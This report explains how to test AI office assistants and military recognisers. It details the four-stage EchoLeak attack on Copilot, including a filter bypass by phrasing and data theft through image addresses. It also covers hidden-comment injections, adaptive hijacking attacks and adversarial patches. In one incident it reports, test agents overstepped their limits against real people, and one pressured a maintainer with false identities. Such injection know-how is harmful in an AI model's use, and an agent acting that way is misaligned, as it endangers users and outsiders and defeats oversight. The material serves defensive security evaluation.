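Delaying a useful system does harm. If the assistant would save each of the ministry's 5,000 staff ten minutes a day, a delay of six months, or about 125 working days, would waste some 104,000 hours of work. An army that waits for a better recogniser may lose soldiers to tanks that the current one would have found. Assessors tend to be blamed when a system they approved fails but rarely when a useful one arrives late, so they have a reason to keep asking for more studies.

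Supporters of early assessment reply that it is cheaper than late repair. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted the software engineer Barry Boehm, who estimated that correcting an error typically costs 100 times as much once software is in service as it does while engineers are still writing the requirements. His data came from large projects of the 1970s and earlier, and the ratio is probably much lower for an online assistant that a supplier can update overnight. But a quick update won't recover leaked files or retrain staff who have forgotten how to do the work. FDD says its proposals are a way to make the adoption of agents sustainable, and that it does not want to slow adoption.

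Some delays come from disputes over secrecy rather than from the analysis. The missile defence assessors delivered their classified report in August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988, mostly because they and the Pentagon could not agree on what to publish. Even then, the Pentagon withheld the last three chapters, on countermeasures and survival under attack. The assessors said that this stifled public debate without keeping anything from an enemy.

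How long an assessment should take depends on how much harm the system could do in the meantime. The ministry could set a six-week deadline for its tabletop exercise and let staff use the assistant during the exercise to write drafts based on public documents. It would let the assistant access mailboxes and send messages only after the exercise and the tests that follow from it.

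## Testing AI office assistants and agents

The invented ministry's assistant can open confidential files, reads mail from strangers and can send messages. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": private data, text that an attacker may have written, and a way to get data out. The combination is dangerous because the model can't reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from the clerk's, as in the parking enquiry.

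An outsider can steal data through an AI assistant only if the assistant can read private files, takes in text that could carry the outsider's instructions, and can send data out of the system. Removing the ability to send data out prevents theft but not sabotage, because an outsider might still make the assistant delete files or write a misleading summary. An assistant that answers outside mail from internal files needs all three abilities, so the ministry has to rely on safeguards between them and test whether those safeguards work.

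### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an e-mail. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack worked if the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the e-mail while looking for an answer, even if the victim had not opened the e-mail or clicked on anything.

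*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces an attack on Copilot through four stages, and a test for each stage could have exposed the weakness before launch. Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the attackers needed another way to get data out.

1. **The filter on incoming text.** Microsoft had trained a classifier to spot instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim Labs worded the e-mail as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Testers could have rewritten one attack in many styles, including dull office prose.
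2. **The filter on links.** The hidden instructions told Copilot to put a link in its answer, with the stolen data inside the web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. A routine software test that tried every link format the program could display would have found this.
3. **Automatic images.** With a link, the user still had to click. The same gap existed for images, which the program fetches as soon as it displays an answer, and fetching the image delivers the data in its address to the attacker. Testers could have recorded all network traffic while Copilot answered questions.
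4. **The list of approved sites.** A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. Testers could have checked each approved site for services that pass requests on.

The attackers also had to get Copilot to retrieve their e-mail from among thousands. According to Willison, they filled the e-mail with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. They also told Copilot not to mention the e-mail in its answer, so the victim saw at most a broken image.

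A tester who sent only crude attacks would have seen the incoming filter block them all and might have passed the product. Each safeguard is therefore worth testing with the earlier ones switched off. With the incoming filter off, even a clumsily worded instruction would have revealed the gap in the link filter, so testers would not have needed Aim Labs' skill at wording. Only the supplier can switch off its own filters, so a buyer who wants this test has to ask for it in the contract.

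Microsoft began repairing the flaw by April 2025 and finished the repairs on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content, and that customers can reportedly stop Copilot from using outside mail in some situations. That option restores a boundary but makes Copilot less useful.

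Reddy and Gujral also match each stage to controls, such as least privilege and limits on information flow, in the NIST catalogue that US agencies use to authorise systems. An assessor using that catalogue in 2024 could have marked several of these controls as present. For example, Microsoft had a rule about outside sites, but it contained an unsafe exception that an assessor would have found only by trying to get data out.

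### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers reported at least three more sets of flaws in Copilot in 2026. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the security firm Varonis chained three bugs into an attack called SearchLeak, which put mail and stored files at risk after a single click. In August, Varonis described CoSnitch, which used malicious web addresses and false entries in Copilot's long-term memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its servers. False memory entries are a particular problem for testers because the harm may occur in a later conversation with no hostile text.

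On 3 December Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three attacks that again needed only an unread e-mail. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or program code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, the isolated environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind all three attacks between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no real-world use of ReLeak, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls it a campaign to steal data from victims.

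*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Cato team had exposed a similar flaw about a year earlier and concluded that "too little progress has been made". A security firm benefits from saying so, but the record supports it. Microsoft closed each route for stealing data after someone had found it, and researchers then found others. A ministry that tests only for published flaws will therefore learn whether the supplier has installed its patches, but little about flaws that have not yet been found.

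### Mapping permissions and planting secrets

Testers can begin with a map of the ways in, the private data and the ways out. The ways in are all the places where an outsider can put text that the assistant will read. The ways out should include everything that researchers used against Copilot, not only the send button. Part of the invented ministry's map might look like this:

| Way in | Private data within reach | Way out | What testers check |
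|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail from the public | All mail in the clerk's mailbox | A message the assistant sends | Recipients and attachments of every message |
| Attachment from a contractor | Shared project files | An image address in an answer | All network requests while the answer loads |
| Calendar invitation | Calendars of senior officials | A link that a clerk may click | Web addresses containing unexpected data |
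| Shared document | Personnel files | A saved file with a public link | Changes to sharing settings |
| Web page | Earlier conversations | Code the assistant runs | Connections from the code environment |

An attacker can combine any way into the assistant with any kind of private data and any way out, so five of each would give 125 routes. That is too many to test thoroughly by hand, but mapping them usually reveals permissions that serve no purpose. If the assistant has no reason to open personnel files, removing that access eliminates 25 routes before testing starts.

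The testers then plant realistic secret documents, each containing a different made-up marker, such as the name of a nonexistent project or an invented bank account number. If a marker turns up in outgoing traffic, they know which document leaked and by which route. They should also search for scrambled or translated markers, because an attacker can tell the assistant to disguise what it sends. Markers can also reveal near misses, such as when the assistant opens a secret file unrelated to the clerk's question but sends nothing out.

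### Delivering the attacks

Testers should put hostile instructions wherever an outsider could. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a checklist for new suppliers with a comment hidden from human readers. The comment tells the agent to look up the suppliers' bank details and e-mail them to an outside address. The user, who only asked the agent to go through the checklist, sees it completed.

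An attack tests an assistant only if the assistant receives it. In one published test that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent. The test program recognised only four descriptions of where to put the hostile text. When it met any other, it left the text out without warning but still counted the run as an attack. Testers can avoid this by confirming from the logs that the assistant read the hostile text. For a product that searches for relevant mail, as Copilot does, they should report separately how often the search picked up the hostile message and how often the assistant then obeyed it, because a low leak rate may only mean that the message was badly written for the search.

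### Scoring attacks and usefulness together

The same audit found a scoring error that affected the result more. The program counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. An agent that ignored the hostile comment and looked up suppliers in the database, as the user had asked, therefore counted as hijacked. Shaw rescored the same 258 runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One small model had a published attack success rate of 62.8%. In a corrected test, the rate was 0%: the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

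Shaw's corrections lowered the numbers, but correcting other mistakes, such as missing a leak because the assistant had encoded the data, would raise them. Even careful scoring methods can give different results. In *INFUSE*, a collection of tests from October 2026, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, while fixed rules counted 15.4%. A ministry can reduce such disagreements by defining success narrowly in advance, for example as "the marker from document 12 reached an address outside the ministry", and keeping full logs so that others can rescore the runs.

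Testers also have to measure whether the assistant still does its job, because an assistant that refuses to read mail would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo, a free test environment developed at ETH Zurich, measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, how many it completes during an attack, and how many attacks succeed. *DefenseComposer (2026)* also records every action that changes something, such as sending a message or editing a file. This catches attacks that partly succeeded, such as when the agent attached the secret file to a draft but didn't send it.

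Suppose a new filter cuts leaks in the invented ministry's test from 14 in 200 attacks to 2, but also makes the assistant fail at 60 of 200 ordinary tasks. Staff may paste documents into a private chatbot instead, which could leak more than the filter prevents. An official who saw only the leak results would approve the filter without knowing about this risk.

### CAISI's hijacking experiments

Testing a system against a fixed list of attacks measures its resistance only to those attacks. *AutoPI (2026)* notes that most published attack success rates still come from such lists, and that attackers who adapt have repeatedly overturned those results. Shaw cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences, with success rates above 50%.

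CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) shows the size of the effect most clearly. "Hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

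The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had kept aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those tasks, so the increase can't come from tailoring the wording to each task. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the ministry's systems.

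In another experiment, CAISI looked at five attackers' tasks of very different seriousness:

- sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a login code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- e-mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

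On average, these attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. Success rates and potential harm also differed greatly between tasks. The malicious program often succeeded and could give an attacker a foothold for many other attacks. The theft of files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless e-mail. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task separately.

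The model in these experiments is now two years old, and newer ones resist such attacks much better. But the jump from 11% to 81% is still a reason not to rely on old attacks alone when testing a new model. A ministry can run AgentDojo itself using Inspect Evals' public version, *AgentDojo*. Suppliers can practise on it too, so a system that scores well still needs testing by a red team.

### Results from 2026

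A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan provides the largest set of comparable results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

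These rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they include every attempt, even clumsy first tries, whereas CAISI counted only a finished attack. The competitors also knew more than the sender of the parking enquiry would, since they could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. For this reason Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That seems to understate the models' vulnerability, because the rates are averages over hundreds of people of unequal skill, and the best of them could succeed more often.

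After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks taken from one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Red teams could save time by developing attacks against the most resistant model they can get and trying them on the one they plan to buy. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the supplier's training seemed to matter more than general ability.

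Newer models have better results, though most of these were published by their suppliers. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1%. For Claude Opus 5, released in the summer, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

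In September Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most resistant model yet on that outside test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and that the injection tests included this arrangement. A ministry that rents the model through another service without this arrangement would be using a different system from the one Anthropic tested.

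So there is progress, but the measured rate for a 2026 model ranges from zero to more than three-quarters, depending on the setting and the number of tries. The average in *INFUSE* was nearly 20%, partly because it included old and small models. None of these tests used a ministry's mailboxes. Gray Swan has since repeated its competition with new scenarios, according to *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*. It has also started a public contest against finished agent products, which should be closer to what a ministry would deploy.

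### Clinicians as red teamers

Security specialists are good at finding ways to steal data, but they may not notice that a medical summary has left out a drug allergy. In an exercise that ended around the start of 2025, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office had clinicians and health analysts from the military look for such faults. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise with more than 200 participants, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The participants compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

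That number is a poor measure of how safe the models were, because it depends on how long people looked and how the organisers treated duplicates, and a potential vulnerability may turn out to be trivial. The lasting benefit could be the examples themselves. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects to turn them into test data for judging future suppliers. The invented ministry could copy this cheaply by giving 20 experienced clerks an afternoon to try to make the assistant get old, closed cases wrong, and saving each failure as a test for the next version.

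### Filtering, training and limiting permissions

Filters inspect text entering or leaving the model. They are quick to add and stop unskilled attackers, but EchoLeak got past both an input filter and an output filter. Filters can also block legitimate work. Shaw tested a filter in which a second model judged each action of an agent running on a recent OpenAI model. The filter did not improve security, and the agent failed 11.5% of ordinary tasks. A related technique marks outside text as untrusted and tells the model not to obey it. This makes attacks harder but still depends on the model following that instruction.

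Training makes the model less inclined to follow instructions in the material it reads. This probably explains much of the improvement in recent Claude models, and staff don't have to do anything differently. But the buyer can't inspect the training, and resistance in one setting may not carry over to another, as Opus 4.6 showed. OpenAI, like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

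Ordinary software outside the model enforces limits on permissions. It checks each action before it happens and blocks forbidden ones, even when hostile text has led the model to attempt them. A simple version gives the agent only the tools the user's request requires, so an agent asked to summarise a letter can't send mail. More elaborate versions track where each piece of data came from. For the ministry, such a system could refuse to send a personnel file to any address that first appeared in an outside e-mail. Microsoft has developed a method of this kind called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

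When Shaw gave the agent only the tools each request needed, the one attack out of 43 that had worked no longer did, and the agent lost little of its usefulness. Shaw acknowledges that one attack is far too few to prove this defence better than the others. The stronger argument is that a fixed rule does not depend on how persuasively the attacker writes. Rules can still have holes, such as the Teams service on Copilot's approved list, but an engineer can check every entry on a list of 50 approved sites, while nobody can check every possible e-mail. Permission limits also fail when a task needs all three parts of Willison's trifecta. If a clerk asks the assistant to answer a citizen's letter using the citizen's file, the software has to let data from that file go to an outside address.

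It therefore makes sense for a ministry to restrict permissions first, choose a model that resists attacks well, and use filters mainly to flag attacks. It should test these defences separately as well as together, or it won't know which of them is stopping attacks.

### What governments published before deployment

On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave almost all of the department's workforce access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. According to the announcement, all tools on the platform were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, which made them "secure for operational use". Impact levels are the Pentagon's security categories for cloud services, so this certification, like the civilian cloud authorisations, is not evidence that the tools can resist prompt injection. The announcement included no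 results from test attacks on the assistant.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such results since. It may well have run tests and kept them secret, which would be reasonable for details that could help an attacker. But DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found staff who had received little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data, and officials did not answer its detailed questions before publication. One defence official said the tool drew on stored web content by default and users had not been trained to switch this off. Because outsiders can write web content, the default matters for security as well as accuracy. By the end of August 2026, the platform had reached 1.7 million users and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to MeriTalk (2026).

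The Air Force had disclosed slightly more about NIPRGPT, an earlier assistant. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* says that a certified red team had extensively tested both the infrastructure and the models, but that answer gives no results. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* recounts that the Army nevertheless blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance.

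The Pentagon also plans to test AI on a more delicate task, helping to decide how information should be classified. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered a small trial of ACME, an Air Force system built for this purpose, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single reference for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The Air Force has described high error rates and frequent over-classification in the present process, and the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

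Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such errors but might also cause them to happen faster. An enemy could also piece together a secret from individually harmless documents. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use or whether it had concerns about them. A fair trial would compare ACME with human classifiers on the same documents. It would count secrets marked too low separately from harmless papers marked too high, because the first error can expose a plan and the second usually only delays people. The trial should also include documents with hidden instructions to lower their classification. An insider who wanted to release a secret could write such a document, or a foreign official whose letter ends up in the files.

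Civilian bodies have sometimes been more cautious. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot because it might send House data to cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced a Copilot trial for thousands of staff. The House had objected to where data went in normal use, not to the risk of hostile e-mail, but its ban also covered the months in which EchoLeak worked.

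California has a more general procedure. State bodies complete the form in the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), rating the system, its data and the work it supports. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole, so an assistant that only drafts routine letters would get a high rating if it could read highly sensitive files. This suits office assistants better than the federal test of whether AI output is a principal basis for a decision, which gives little weight to what an assistant can access. Systems with a moderate or high rating need a longer assessment, and the department may audit low ratings. The blank form is public, but completed forms are confidential.

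### Running the tests safely

Testing an agent can harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a test of how well AI agents solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

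The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because the institute was not monitoring the test live. The institute now requires a justification for internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and advises evaluators to contain agents in ways that do not depend on their good behaviour.

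The ministry's test is less dangerous, but its assistant can send mail, and a red team may use a second AI agent to invent attacks. Both should run on a separate copy of the mail system, filled with invented people and planted secrets. Every outside address should lead to a server the testers control, and the network should block all other traffic. The instructions should state what is out of bounds, and someone with authority to stop the runs should watch them. CAISI also advises evaluators to check the records of test runs for cheating, since an agent that finds a loophole may get a good score without doing the task.

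If testers must use the live system for a final check, they need to list every hostile message they plant so that they can delete them all afterwards. The assistant could retrieve a forgotten message months later when a clerk asks about parking permits, for example.

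## Testing military AI from the model to the field

An enemy can attack the hypothetical vehicle recogniser with paint, netting, smoke, a bright light or a radio jammer and watch which of them works, whereas an attacker usually has to reach the ministry's assistant with text. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office (CDAO) divides the testing of such military systems into four categories, defined in its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). Testers examine the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who work with it, and the complete system on representative missions against realistic adversaries.

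| Category | What testers measure | Attacks they try | What the results can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | How many vehicles it finds and how many labels are right | Altered image files, poisoned training data | Whether paint or cloth would have the same effect |
| Model inside its system | Whether correct markers reach the map in time | Printed patches, jamming, false positions | What operators do with a wrong marker |
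| People with the system | Whether operators notice errors, and how quickly | False markers at busy moments | How the same people behave under fire |
| Operational trial | Whether the unit completes its mission | Whatever the opposing force chooses | Tricks the opposing force didn't think of |

If a field trial leads engineers to retrain the model, testers have to go back and repeat the earlier tests on the new version.

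### The four sets of data

In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data:

- **Training data** are the examples from which the model learns. They may be real, synthetic or both, and testers may not use them to judge how the system performs in operations.
- **Validation data** come from the same population. Developers use them to see how well the model is learning and to adjust settings, such as how long training runs.
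- **Test data** measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them so that both evaluate it in the same way.
- **Independent test data** have no example in common with the other three sets, and developers don't get to see them. They should resemble real operations and include conditions that are new to the model.

A developer who had the independent pictures could train the recogniser on them, and it would then score well by memorising them. Developers can also inflate the score by accident. Suppose they build 20 versions of the recogniser, each of which would get 90% of pictures right in the long run, and test them all on the same 100 pictures. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 95% or 96% by luck alone. The developers choose that version and report its score, but it would get only about 90% of new pictures right.

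The rule against common examples does not ensure that the test data differ much from the training data. Two video frames taken a second apart count as different examples, even though they show the same tank in the same light. The army would learn more by holding back whole places, seasons and vehicles for testing, such as everything it filmed at one range in winter. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which would expose this problem. It also expects the independent set to grow, which is sensible because developers learn something about the hidden pictures each time testers explain a failure.

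### Testing the model alone

Testers first run the recogniser on stored pictures. Suppose these contain 200 military vehicles, and it finds 180 of them but also marks 20 civilian lorries as military. Its recall, the share of military vehicles it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its military labels that are right, is also 90%. Precision would fall sharply on a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian.

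In a white-box attack, the tester has access to the model's internal numbers. To make a digital adversarial example, the tester uses them to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for "tank", nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this until the label changes. A person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. In a black-box attack, the tester can't see inside the model and has to query it or develop the attack on a similar one.

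To carry out a digital attack, an enemy would have to alter image files somewhere between the camera and the model. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder with that much access to a network could probably do something more destructive. The digital attack is still worth running as a test because it takes little effort and quickly exposes a fragile model.

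Testers can check defences against data poisoning by planting their own poison, such as the mislabelled tanks with yellow squares, in a copy of the training collection. They see whether the developer's checks catch the pictures and, if not, whether a model trained on that copy misses the marked tanks. This measures the defences against a trick the testers already know. They can also paste thousands of candidate marks onto pictures of tanks and look for one that changes the model's label for nearly every picture. But they can't try every possible mark, so a clean result doesn't prove that nobody poisoned the data.

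### Printed patches outdoors

A physical adversarial example has to work after printing, in different weather and at a distance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, identify three limits on an attacker who prints a pattern for a vehicle's roof. A printer can't reproduce every colour, the roof has limited flat space, and a camera high above blurs fine detail. In their main setting, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so a 2-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

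In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors on the roofs of full-size cars and on the ground around them. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which draws on the same physical measurements, describes more than 7,000 frames of grey, white and blue cars, filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The patches cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 25% to 85%, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). A 25% cut may not hide a car, though. If the detector reports every object above 50% confidence, it still reports a car whose score falls from 90% to 68%.

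Hartnett's team, mostly from the research organisation RAND, hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with and without printed patches in view. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested four versions of a widely used detector, one trained on everyday photographs and three trained further on pictures from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. The team found the printed patches "entirely ineffective" and concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

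Altitude probably explains part of the disagreement. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal fooled one model 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Dust, glare and trees in the desert also made the Jeep harder to detect, and a patch can't hide a vehicle that the detector has already missed. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they judged some results by eye and didn't explore the possible settings systematically. Their result is therefore good evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out against a drone flying high up, but weak evidence that one flying at 30 metres is safe.

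Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes. But a decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the experiment couldn't show whether the decal worked less well in print than on a computer.

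These experiments show that the attack that works best on a computer may not be the best one for the invented recogniser's testers to use on the range. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car cut confidence by 86%, while a roof patch cut it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patch did better, probably because it moves with the car and stays in view.

Testers also need to test a plain sheet the same size as the patch for comparison. Woo and Lee's detector scored 56% on a standard measure of detection accuracy with no patch, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the designed patch. Simply covering the roof therefore caused most of the drop. Without that comparison, the army might spend money defending against designed patterns when a tarpaulin would hide the tank nearly as well.

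The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee say that designing patches with simulated rain and fog doesn't help the attacker, because those patches cut confidence less. But in the same results, those patches reduced accuracy more in all three positions tested. For the army, the sensible measure is how many vehicles the recogniser misses.

### Measured and guaranteed robustness

All these numbers come from attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical guarantee covers every change to a picture within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of. Let x be a picture, f(x) the model's label for it and ε the limit. The guarantee holds for x if f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. A common way to measure distance is to square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

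Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed one way to obtain such guarantees, called randomised smoothing, in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them and chooses the most common label. If at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, are labelled "tank", no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ of 0.25 and p of 99%, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

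A decal 36 pixels wide and 36 high alters 3,888 values, because each pixel has three colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × √3,888, or about 31. This is more than 50 times the limit, so the guarantee, though valid, doesn't cover the decal.

Other methods, called certified patch defences, guarantee that no single patch up to a certain size can change the answer, whatever its pattern. These suit the decal better, though Shrestha and colleagues didn't test any. They don't cover netting over the whole vehicle, or fog or a dirty lens, which change nearly every pixel. The guarantee also means only that a patch won't change the label, not that the label is correct, so it can hold even when the recogniser mistakes a tank for a tractor.

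Guarantees can also reduce accuracy. On a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues gave a correct answer, guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.5, for only 49% of the pictures. Mathematical proof may be more useful for the simpler software around the recogniser's model, such as the code that turns a position in the picture into a position on the map.

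### The model inside the drone

Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, which can change the model's answers. Testers should therefore repeat their tests with the same pictures on the actual hardware. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists five properties to test as engineers combine components: functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. It recommends adding one component at a time, since a part that works alone can behave unexpectedly alongside others.

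The map can be wrong even when every label is correct. If the drone's compass is off by 5 degrees, a tank 1 kilometre away appears about 87 metres from its true position, possibly in a farmyard. Without knowing anything about the model, an enemy can cause similar errors by sending false satellite navigation signals, cut the video link by jamming it, or blind the camera with a strong light.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, shows eight places where an enemy could attack a military AI system. The enemy could arrange a scene so that the army collects misleading training pictures, interfere with the sensors, corrupt the data they send, alter the stored data, tamper with the model, degrade the data it receives in use, query it to extract information,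 or place a patch in its view to mislead it. A team that tests only the model would miss most of these attacks.

The rest of the system can also make an attack less harmful. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printable hull patches designed, with full knowledge of the detection models, to hide hostile uncrewed boats from a camera. Among images in which the detectors had found the boat without a patch, the patches made one detector miss it in 6 of 33 and a larger one in 8 of 35. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. But a radar would still have tracked the boats, and a simple check would flag any radar track without a matching camera detection. None of 420 attempts made a hostile boat look like a harmless type.

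The researchers assumed this check rather than testing it, and an enemy with a jammer might disable the radar too. Still, a second sensor can reveal an error that people would otherwise miss, so that they can investigate it. The army could add a heat camera to the drone, because netting that fools an ordinary camera may not hide a warm engine. Testers would then have to attack both cameras together.

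### People working with the recogniser

CDAO's framework for testing people and AI together covers 13 topics, including workload, the quality of training and whether users know the system's limits. According to the Department of Defense, trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance. The recogniser is much worse in dust than in sunshine, so operators who rely on it equally in both trust it too much in dust or too little in sunshine.

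Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested over-reliance in a well-designed experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise helped but did not fully protect them.

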